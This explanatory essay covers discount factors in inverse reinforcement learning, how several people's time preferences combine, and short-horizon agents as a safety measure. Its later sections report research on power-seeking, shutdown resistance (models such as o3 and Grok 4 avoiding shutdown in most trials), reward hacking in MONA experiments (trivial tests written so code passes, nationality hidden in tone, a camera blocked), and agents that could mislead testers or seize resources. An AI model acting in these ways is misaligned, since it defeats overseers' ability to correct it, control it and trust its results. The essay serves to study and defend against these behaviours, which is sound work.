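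Since the formula works for every γ, behaviour in one environment does not determine γ either. An observer who assumed γ = 0 would find rewards that reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the person as myopic in this way. This assumption does no harm if a program only has to imitate her in the same environment, but it can lead to wrong predictions in a new one.

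Economists ran into the same problem when modelling decisions that unfold over time. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor* (2016), John Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) showed that data on people's choices and circumstances cannot determine the discount factor without further assumptions. Economists therefore usually pick a plausible discount factor in advance and estimate the rest of the model.

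### Evidence that separates value from patience

Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 can accept an offer of 0.1 points now and 1 point at the next step, or decline and get nothing. An observer who knows that she gets nothing by declining can work out the offer's total value from how often she accepts. The table shows how the total changes with the circumstances.

| Change to the offer or the person | Value of the offer | How often she accepts |
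|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 73% |
| Her discount factor is 0.5 | 0.60 | 65% |
| The later reward arrives only half the time | 0.55 | 63% |
| The later reward arrives one step later | 0.91 | 71% |

If the observer knows that her discount factor was 0.9 and then 0.5, the drop from 1 to 0.6 shows that the later reward is 1 point and the immediate one 0.1. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments with a known discount factor, determines the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies people who share a reward function but differ in discount factor and environment. In practice, it is hard to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience, so changing one person's circumstances is usually easier.

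Changing a reward's delay can reveal a person's discount factor when changing its probability does not. Suppose an offer loses 0.45 points of value to her when the later reward arrives only half the time. The later reward must then be worth 0.9 points to her now when it is certain, but this could mean a reward of 1 point with γ = 0.9 or 1.8 points with γ = 0.5. If delaying the reward by one more step lowers its present value from 0.9 to 0.81, then γ must be 0.9.

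The delay is informative because it changes only the future part of the offer. Similarly, to find the discount factor, Magnac and Thesmar require a circumstance that affects expected future utility in a specific way but does not affect what they call the current value. For example, two groups of employees might have the same job and pay, but only one group will earn a larger pension by staying another year. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in how often they quit is evidence of how much they discount the pension.

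Even this may leave several possible discount factors. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) shows that such conditions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set in models with a fixed end. In the fork from Samiei and colleagues, one branch pays 10 points at once and the other pays 50 and then takes 50 away. An agent that is indifferent between the branches could have a γ of about 0.28 or about 0.72, even though the observer knows all the rewards.

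The delay test also assumes exponential discounting. Suppose the later reward is worth 2 points to a person who discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. She values it at 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, as would an exponential discounter with the same δ who expects 1 point. The observer could detect the error by offering the same reward immediately, when she would value it at 2.

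### Learning from people who break their plans

Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can learn from someone who discounts non-exponentially. They assume that the observer knows the person's discount function and has unlimited data from one task. If the person is naive or sophisticated, the observer still can't determine her rewards uniquely, because many changes to the rewards would raise or lower the value of all the actions in a situation by the same amount and so leave her choices the same.

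These changes matter if the observer wants to know what she would do without present bias. Suppose her discount function is 1/(1 + t) and she usually skips exercise. She might lose 2.5 points by exercising and gain 4 at the next step, which makes exercise worth −2.5 + 4/2 = −0.5 to her. Or she might lose 0.5 points and gain nothing, which is also worth −0.5. She would skip exercise equally often in both cases. With γ = 0.9, exercise would be worth 1.1 in the first case and still −0.5 in the second. An assistant meant to help her act more patiently could not tell from her behaviour whether to encourage her to exercise.

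Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is very common. For almost any task that is certain to end, and any reward function for it, some other reward function produces the same behaviour in the observed person but has a different best policy for an exponential agent. The proof covers every γ except D(1), the person's weight on a reward one step away, which is 0.5 here. They also prove that if her discounting is not exponential, the best policy in some tasks is undetermined even with this γ.

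Observing a person who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5 would leave the same doubt about what an agent with γ = 0.9 should do, but the observer could at least find the best policy for the person's own γ. If the person discounts hyperbolically, there is no constant factor for which the observer is guaranteed to find the best policy.

Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can be insufficient to describe such a person's preferences. Their theorems concern evidence from a single task, so further tasks might still help. For example, if the benefit of exercise came one step later, exercise would be worth about −1.17 to the person in the case with a benefit and still −0.5 in the case without one. She would then skip it more often only in the case with a benefit. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

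They cite three attempts to infer rewards from hyperbolic discounters, by Evans and colleagues (2015), Chan and colleagues (2019) and Schultheis and colleagues (2022), but note that none formally establishes which rewards its method can recover. An observer who is unsure about a person's biases can consider combinations of rewards, discount functions and degrees of self-knowledge, and give more credence to those that make the person's behaviour more likely.

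Inconsistent behaviour can be especially informative, and Chan and colleagues note in the title of their paper that irrationality can help reward inference. In the gym example, a membership costs 1 point, exercise costs 16 and the benefit comes one step later. Suppose the observer knows these costs and knows that the person is naive with a discount function of 1/(1 + t). If she buys the membership, the observer can infer that she expects a benefit above 27 points. If she then goes home without exercising, the observer can infer that the benefit is below 32. A person with γ = 0.9 would buy the membership and exercise for any benefit above about 19, so the observer would learn only that lower limit.

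That precision depends on the assumption that she is naive. Someone who buys a membership and goes home may have fallen ill, although this becomes less likely if she does the same every month. Someone who never buys one may expect little benefit, or may be a sophisticated agent who knows she would not go. The observer might tell these two apart by offering a membership with a penalty for missed sessions, since only the sophisticated agent may have a use for the penalty.

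### Averaging people's discount weights

An agent that serves several people has to combine their preferences even when it knows them exactly. Suppose two people share every reward equally, and their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. If the agent averages their weights, rewards at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps have weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.53. It takes 10 points now over 14 at the next step, because the 14 are worth only 9.8. But if both rewards are one step further away, the 10 points are worth 7 and the 14 are worth 7.42, so it plans to wait for the 14. A step later, it applies the same weights to the shorter delays and takes the 10 points instead.

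The patient person always prefers the 14 points and the impatient person always prefers the 10, but the average changes because the impatient person's weights shrink faster as the delay grows. This gives the patient person more influence over choices between distant rewards.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted average of people with the same utility function and different constant discount factors is present-biased in this way. If the discount factors in a large group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on an outcome t periods away is 1/(1 + t). Jackson and Yariv suggest that this may also explain present bias in individuals, since a person who balances several motives with different discount factors would behave like such a group.

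The agent could try to avoid reversals by using one compromise factor, such as 0.7, for both people. But it would then sometimes reject a change that they both want. Suppose a change gives them 47 points now, costs them 140 at the next step and gives them 100 at the step after that:

- With γ = 0.9, the change is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 points.
- With γ = 0.5, it is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 points.
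- With γ = 0.7, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 points.

Jackson and Yariv show that such a case exists for any compromise factor. Their main theorem covers every way of giving a group a utility function, including rules that give priority to the worst-off member. If people's discount factors differ, a rule that respects unanimous preferences must either be time-inconsistent or follow one member's preferences alone, though it can combine the utilities of members who share a discount factor. The conflict arises only with more than two periods, because with two the group could safely use an average factor.

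Voting does not solve the problem either. The table adapts an example from Jackson and Yariv, in which three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare three plans.

| Plan | Points at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Value with γ = 0 | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

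Different majorities prefer Late to Level, Early to Late, and Level to Early. The person with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome, and an agent that followed majority votes could keep switching among the three options without settling on one. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of the paper, states that all non-dictatorial voting methods have this problem.

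Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to make decisions for groups, using coloured tokens in place of dates. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for each blue token, 0.9 cents for each red one and 0.81 cents for each grey one. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) reports that three quarters of the people acting as planners were present-biased and fewer than 2% were consistent. About a third maximised the group's total payoff, and the others also cared about how evenly the payoffs were spread. But the token choices involved no real delays, so they show only that planners' preferences were not stationary.

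### Shifting the weights as time passes

Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, which requires the group to apply the same rule at every evaluation time. Without time invariance, the theorem no longer applies, and a group can give weight to all its members and still keep to its plans.

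To keep to its original plan, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every step. If the two people start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights after one step are about 64% and 36%. The 14 points one step away are then worth about 10.6, so the agent waits for them as planned. Each date keeps the weight it had at the start, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

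After ten steps, however, the patient person has about 99.7% of the weight. The impatient person cares about immediate rewards as much as ever, but the agent almost ignores them. Millner and Heal show that the agent would make the same choices if it maximized a weighted sum of everyone's lifetime utility, counted from the start, with constant weights. On that reading, the agent still treats both people as it did at the start, and the impatient person had most of their influence early on. Millner and Heal think time-invariant preferences are often a poor choice for a fixed group but a more plausible description of decisions between generations.

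Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar result for reinforcement learning agents. His example is an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

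| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays once and plans to work from then on. At each later step it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no ranking based only on the present situation can avoid this in general. He requires the individual and combined rankings to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, much as in his 2019 paper. If two options rank equally under every objective, they must also rank equally in the combined ranking. The method must also work for any set of objectives and take account of each one.

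A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values. Suppose two policies are equally good under the work objective but not under the play objective. The combined ranking of these policies depends only on the play objective, so it must use that objective's discount factor. When two policies differ only under the work objective, the combined ranking must use the work objective's discount factor. One discount factor cannot meet both requirements if the two objectives' factors differ.

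His fix is to let the agent's rewards depend on its past through one extra number for each objective, however long that past is. At every step, the agent multiplies each number by that objective's discount factor and divides it by a common factor. If the numbers for play and work both start at 1 and the common factor is 1, they are 0.5 and 0.9 after one step. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work.

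Pitis leaves the common factor undetermined. It could be set to the largest individual discount factor or chosen to keep the weights adding up to 1. The choice rescales all the weights together, so it does not affect decisions from a given history, but it does affect comparisons between lives that begin with different histories. He treats the choice as a question about values that mathematics does not settle.

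He also objects to having the agent follow the first step's preferences forever. As a compromise, he suggests that each step move the weights partway back towards their original values, or towards people's current preferences. A number η from 0 to 1 sets how much of the old weighting remains. In one test, the preference for constant play gradually changed to a preference for occasional play. With η = 1, the agent played once and worked forever, which was worth 3.20 by its original preferences. With η = 0.9, it played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every ten steps, which was worth about 3.11 by the same measure. A small loss of consistency therefore gave the later preferences some influence.

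### Falling social discount rates

Governments face a similar problem when experts recommend different discount rates. In 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the discount weights that their rates imply, which produces a rate that falls with time. If half the experts recommend 1% a year and half 5%, the rate starts at 3%. It falls to about 1.5% after 50 years and 1.1% after 100, and eventually approaches the lowest recommended rate, 1%, because the experts who recommend 5% give distant outcomes hardly any weight.

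This is the same mathematics as averaging over unknown hazard rates, but there the agent keeps to its plans because each year that a reward survives is evidence of a lower hazard rate. If experts disagree about ethics, the passing of another year is no evidence that the patient ones were right. A government that averages their views again each year goes back to a 3% discount rate for the near future, so it may abandon its earlier plans.

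Such plans may still be stable in a weaker sense. *Discounting Under Disagreement* finds that group plans based on differing time preferences are inconsistent but renegotiation-proof, meaning they survive proposals to change them. In the earlier example, taking the 10 points would require the consent of the patient person, who would be worse off.

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) finds that all planners who accept that their own ethical views may change agree on the long-run discount rate, even though they still hold different theories of welfare.

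This can happen in a simple model. Suppose one planner discounts by 1% a year and another by 5%, and each expects a 2.5% chance per year of switching to the other's view. If both discount each future year at the rate they will hold by then, the weights they give to future years eventually fall at the same rate, about 2.3% a year. The planner who started at 1% still gives every future date more weight than the other does. Under Weitzman's average, the long-run rate would instead be 1%.

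The agreement may also matter in practice. *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022) applies the idea to the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and reports that the range of costs planners recommend shrinks fivefold if they allow for one change of view every 40 years. Someone certain that pure time preference should be zero has no reason to join this agreement, so the proposal helps only with people who have some doubt.

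### What the agent has to know, and when

A designer cannot choose a single discount factor for a group without knowing what the group's members value. Suppose a reward one step away is worth 10 points to a person with γ = 0.9 and 2 points to a person with γ = 0.5. The delay reduces its combined value from 12 to 10, which corresponds to a group discount factor of about 0.83. If the reward is instead worth 2 points to the first person and 10 to the second, its combined value falls to 6.8, a factor of about 0.57. The agent therefore needs to know each person's discount factor together with that person's rewards.

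The agent's design also has to specify whose preferences count. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* argues that designers should identify the people an agent serves before turning to its technical design. It describes a legal duty of impartiality that forbids favouritism but does not require equal weights. Behaviour determines each person's rewards only up to a choice of unit, so the weights cannot be learned from behaviour alone. Someone has to decide how a unit of one person's reward compares with a unit of another's.

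If all the options bring only immediate rewards, the agent can choose without knowing anyone's discount factor. It needs the discount factors before its first decision that trades earlier rewards against later ones. An agent that mistakes impatience for a weak desire would undervalue a reward when it is near and overvalue it when it is far away. If the person from the start of this section really has γ = 0.9 and the agent assumes 0.99, it values her prize at 1.11 points instead of 2.87 when she can have it immediately, and at 0.90 instead of 0.35 when it is 20 steps away.

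The agent can correct such an error later if it has kept count of the steps. Suppose it has used a factor of 0.9 for someone for ten steps and then learns that the right factor is 0.8. It can lower that person's weight from 0.35 to 0.11 of its starting value and replan. Changing its plan does not make the agent inconsistent, because it has learned something new. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* likewise notes that a system serving different people over time generally has to remember some of the past.

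Designers also have to choose how much weight to give new members, and better estimates cannot settle that choice. If a third person joins the pair after ten steps with a weight of 1, the original members have weights of about 0.35 and 0.001, so the newcomer gets about 74% of the total. If the agent resets everyone's weight to 1 instead, the impatient member regains an equal say, but the agent may abandon plans that the patient member was relying on. Designers could avoid the shifting weights by applying one discount factor to everyone, but the agent would then override the time preferences of anyone who discounts differently. Pitis asks whether there is an objective time preference that would justify using a single factor.

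## Agents built to care only about the near future

Even if no time preference is objectively right, a designer might choose one for safety. Mistakes in specifying an agent's values may do less harm if the agent cares only about the near future. The plans that worry safety researchers most, such as gathering resources or escaping human control, usually require a sacrifice now for a later benefit. On this view, designers should settle time preference early, whether or not it comes first logically.

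Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step. It could instead spend ten steps taking control of extra servers, earning nothing, and then earn 5 points per step forever. Under a constant discount factor γ, taking the servers is worthwhile only if 5γ¹⁰ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.85. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore leaves them alone, whatever its points represent.

### Four ways to shorten an agent's horizon

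A designer can set the discount factor γ to zero, so that the agent counts only the reward for its current action. A low discount factor, such as γ = 0.5 per step, gives later rewards a small but nonzero weight. A hard cut-off counts only rewards within a fixed number of steps. Episode boundaries divide the agent's operation into separate runs, and the agent counts only rewards from the current run.

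The last column of the table shows the most points the agent would give up now to stop operators from shutting it down after the current step, assuming it earns 1 point per step while it runs.

| Design | Weight after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, for comparison | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 99 |
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 1 |
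| Cut-off after ten steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Ten-step episode, at the first step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Ten-step episode, at the last step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large enough prize can overcome a steep discount rate. With γ = 0.5, 2 million points in 20 steps are worth about 1.9 points now, so the agent would give up 1 point now to get them. The other three designs exclude such a prize, however large. But a cut-off that moves forward with the agent makes the agent time-inconsistent, as in Lattimore and Hutter's example of an agent with a two-step window. An episode that ends at a fixed time avoids this problem, but an agent that can postpone the end has a reason to do so.

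### Patience and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how an agent's patience affects its interest in keeping options open. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a given situation, they took the best value it could obtain from there under each of many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for the situation itself, and averaged the results.

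For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hall that leads to three rooms, where it can stay in whichever it likes best. We don't know its goal, so we draw the reward per step for shutdown, the hall and each room at random between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, the agent compares only shutdown with the hall, and shutdown is better half the time. With γ = 0.5, shutdown is better 37.5% of the time. With γ close to 1, the hall's reward hardly matters, so shutdown is better only when it beats all three rooms, which happens 25% of the time. If there were 99 rooms, an agent with γ close to 1 would prefer shutdown only about 1% of the time, but an agent with γ = 0.1 would still prefer it about 45% of the time.

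Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every discount factor γ. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under certain conditions, at least as many ways of assigning rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Few environments have the exact symmetry this requires. Their result that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown is more widely applicable, but it concerns agents that maximise average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. They also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

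Impatience doesn't entirely remove an agent's incentive to seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that less patient agents might tend to accumulate short-term power, while patient ones accumulate long-term power.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting reward functions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states and three rooms lay outside it, a patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland 97% of the time. So either designers could make agents safe by adding harmless states, or a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, the number of states is weak evidence of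 whether the agent will avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one at random. The theorems show why patience matters when an agent's goal is arbitrary, but we cannot use them to work out how likely a particular agent is to resist shutdown.

### Patience and shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under some plausible conditions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers to be shut down. One condition is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

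A more patient agent will give up more now to avoid being shut down later. Thornley imagines an agent that tries to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But if operators are about to shut it down before the second step, the same preference makes it willing to give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

A designer can't easily set the discount factor, γ, so that an agent invests in long-term projects but doesn't resist shutdown. Suppose the designer wants an agent to give up 10 points now for a project that yields 100 points after ten steps. This requires a γ above about 0.79. An agent with such a γ would also give up 10 points to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose the 100.

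Thornley regards impatience as a promising way to limit this problem, but only if interfering with the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Less patient agents tend to be less useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests that the solution may be to give agents preferences that depend on what people ask for. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running but still stop on request. If so, its patience would not make it resist shutdown. Training such a preference reliably is difficult. Thornley warns that an agent trained not to interfere with its shutdown button may learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training, and that a patient agent would accept losses to find others.

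### Confining an agent to one episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a theoretical agent designed to have no use for power over the outside world. The agent works with a human operator in a closed room and maximises only the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and opening the door ends the episode. By then the agent has received all of that episode's reward, so it gains nothing from what happens outside.

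The room is as important as the short horizon because an agent that wasn't confined might increase its reward by doing something outside before the episode ended. Even a confined agent could have a reason to flatter or mislead the operator, who might then carry bad advice out of the room. The design removes the agent's motive for seeking outside power but does not guarantee that its work is good for the world.

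The proof also applies only in the limit, after the agent has learned enough. Before that, the agent might wrongly believe that events outside could raise its reward for the episode. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only an informal argument for this early period, that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door early brings no more reward. According to the paper, BoMAI is also impractical because it relies on calculations that no computer could carry out in a reasonable time.

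*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. It proposes that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

They favour a ban over safety tests because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, explains that testers may have to give a system a real opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would try.

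A regulator would still need a way to decide which agents plan for the long term. The discount factor used in training would be a poor guide, because a system can learn to plan far ahead even when it is rewarded only for the next step.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a very short training horizon with human foresight. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Training adjusts each action using only that action's reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. The reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

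In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the task. Under MONA, the reward for the code did not influence how the model wrote the tests. The model earned a lower measured reward than under ordinary reinforcement learning, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

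The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone. It described one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh and unfavourably when she was English, although the figures were the same. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

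In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in the rewritten application, yet it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor cause one.

In the third experiment, set on a simple grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the episode. With a longer horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

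The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues estimated how useful each rewritten application was by having a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan. The agent learned to pass nationality to that copy, so the hidden code returned even though the agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead.

MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step. The model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, or mislead the overseer about the value of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it.

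Developers who use MONA give up effective strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

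Designers who use MONA still have to decide what they value. Each reward has to include the action's long-term value, as in Pitis's construction with γ = 0. The overseer estimates that value, so the approval reflects the overseer's own values and time preference.

### A cheap goal with a three-year half-life

One 2026 suggestion is to give an AI a goal about a tungsten cube on a desk, discounted at about 21% a year. Half of the possible utility then falls in the first three years, the period when the AI is assumed to be in use.

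Discounting makes it easier for people to offer the AI a good deal. If they keep the cube in place for ten years, the AI gets about 90% of the possible utility. Even if it expects them to remove the cube after that, it could gain at most the other 10% by seizing control of the desk. If a failed attempt would mean losing the cube, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. Without discounting, the endless period after year ten would matter far more than the first ten years.

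The proposal presents the cube as an alternative to making an AI care about immediate reward. With the cube, it would be easier to say how well a situation satisfies the AI's goal, and satisfying that goal would not interfere with training. But according to the proposal, AIs will probably want reward anyway, and strengthening this desire may be easier than adding a new one. The deal would fail if the AI had another goal that it did not discount and cared about more than the cube.

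### Far-sighted systems from short-sighted training

An agent trained on an objective that leaves out the future may still take the future into account. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step reward hacking, so a model that has acquired a "character" from other training may still pursue such plans. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only for the near term might still learn to pursue goals of its own while it works.

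A related argument is that short-term agents need to understand long-term consequences to be useful, and nobody knows how to train that understanding without also producing long-term goals. In principle, an agent could predict events a century ahead and still always prefer one paperclip now to 100 in a minute, but training might not produce such an agent.

Designers would therefore have to measure how far ahead the finished system plans, for example by giving it a chance to build a tool that would be useful only later. The test could mislead them if the system understood what was being tested.

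### Drastic action and slow harm

A short horizon does not protect against harmful plans that work quickly. In the server example, an agent with γ = 0.5 did not take the servers because doing so required ten steps. If it required only one step, the plan would be worthwhile for any agent with γ above 0.2.

Impatience can also make an agent reckless. Suppose a careful method is certain to cure a disease in five steps, while a dangerous one has a 10% chance of curing it in one step and otherwise fails for good. With γ = 0.5, the careful method is worth about 0.03 of an immediate cure and the dangerous one 0.05. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous method, whereas an agent with γ = 0.99 would strongly prefer the careful one.

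Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that current language models understand the request better than that. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect people to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer suggests that good values can prevent harm that a short horizon would not prevent, though an answer to a question is limited evidence of how an agent would act.

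Models have resisted shutdown even when they had little to gain beyond finishing a short task. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

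Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind stopped three models from resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply with it. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But if models resist to finish their current task, making them care less about the distant future won't stop them.

Steep discounting can concentrate an agent's motive to resist shutdown near the end of a task. If an agent with γ = 0.5 will earn 100 points for finishing, it would give up only about 0.1 points to avoid shutdown when the reward is ten steps away, but as many as 50 when the reward is one step away.

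The opposite problem is harm that develops slowly. An agent that discounts at the cube's rate gives an outcome 30 years away about one thousandth of its weight, so it would approve a chemical that brings 1 point of benefit now and causes 900 points of harm in 30 years. It would cause this harm without working against anyone. Under MONA, an overseer who foresaw the harm could refuse approval, but the agent would have little reason to look for harms the overseer had missed.

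### Long-running work

Developers want agents that can carry out long projects, and some evaluations reflect this. Terminal-Bench-Science, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents on scientific research workflows. An agent that ignored everything after its next action would do badly at such work unless something else planned ahead for it.

Designers could divide a project into short steps and let people or other programs plan the sequence. The agent could keep a written plan and learn to follow it because overseers approved of doing so during training. Each decision would then come from short-sighted training, but the system as a whole would pursue a distant result. The designers could not assume that the system was safe just because the discount factor γ was zero, since the plan might contain the strategy they wanted to avoid.

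Testing whether long-running agents accept shutdown is useful whatever their discount factor. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory (the record of an agent's steps through a task) into such a test. Testers could interrupt the same project near its beginning and near its end to see whether the agent becomes less willing to stop as the result gets closer.

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole project. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards over a fixed number of steps and relies on approval for what comes later. Lengthening the horizon usually makes the agent more capable but gives it more opportunity for reward hacking. Thorstad calls the performance lost to safety measures a "safety tax", and argues that whether that loss is justified depends on how strongly agents resist shutdown and why.
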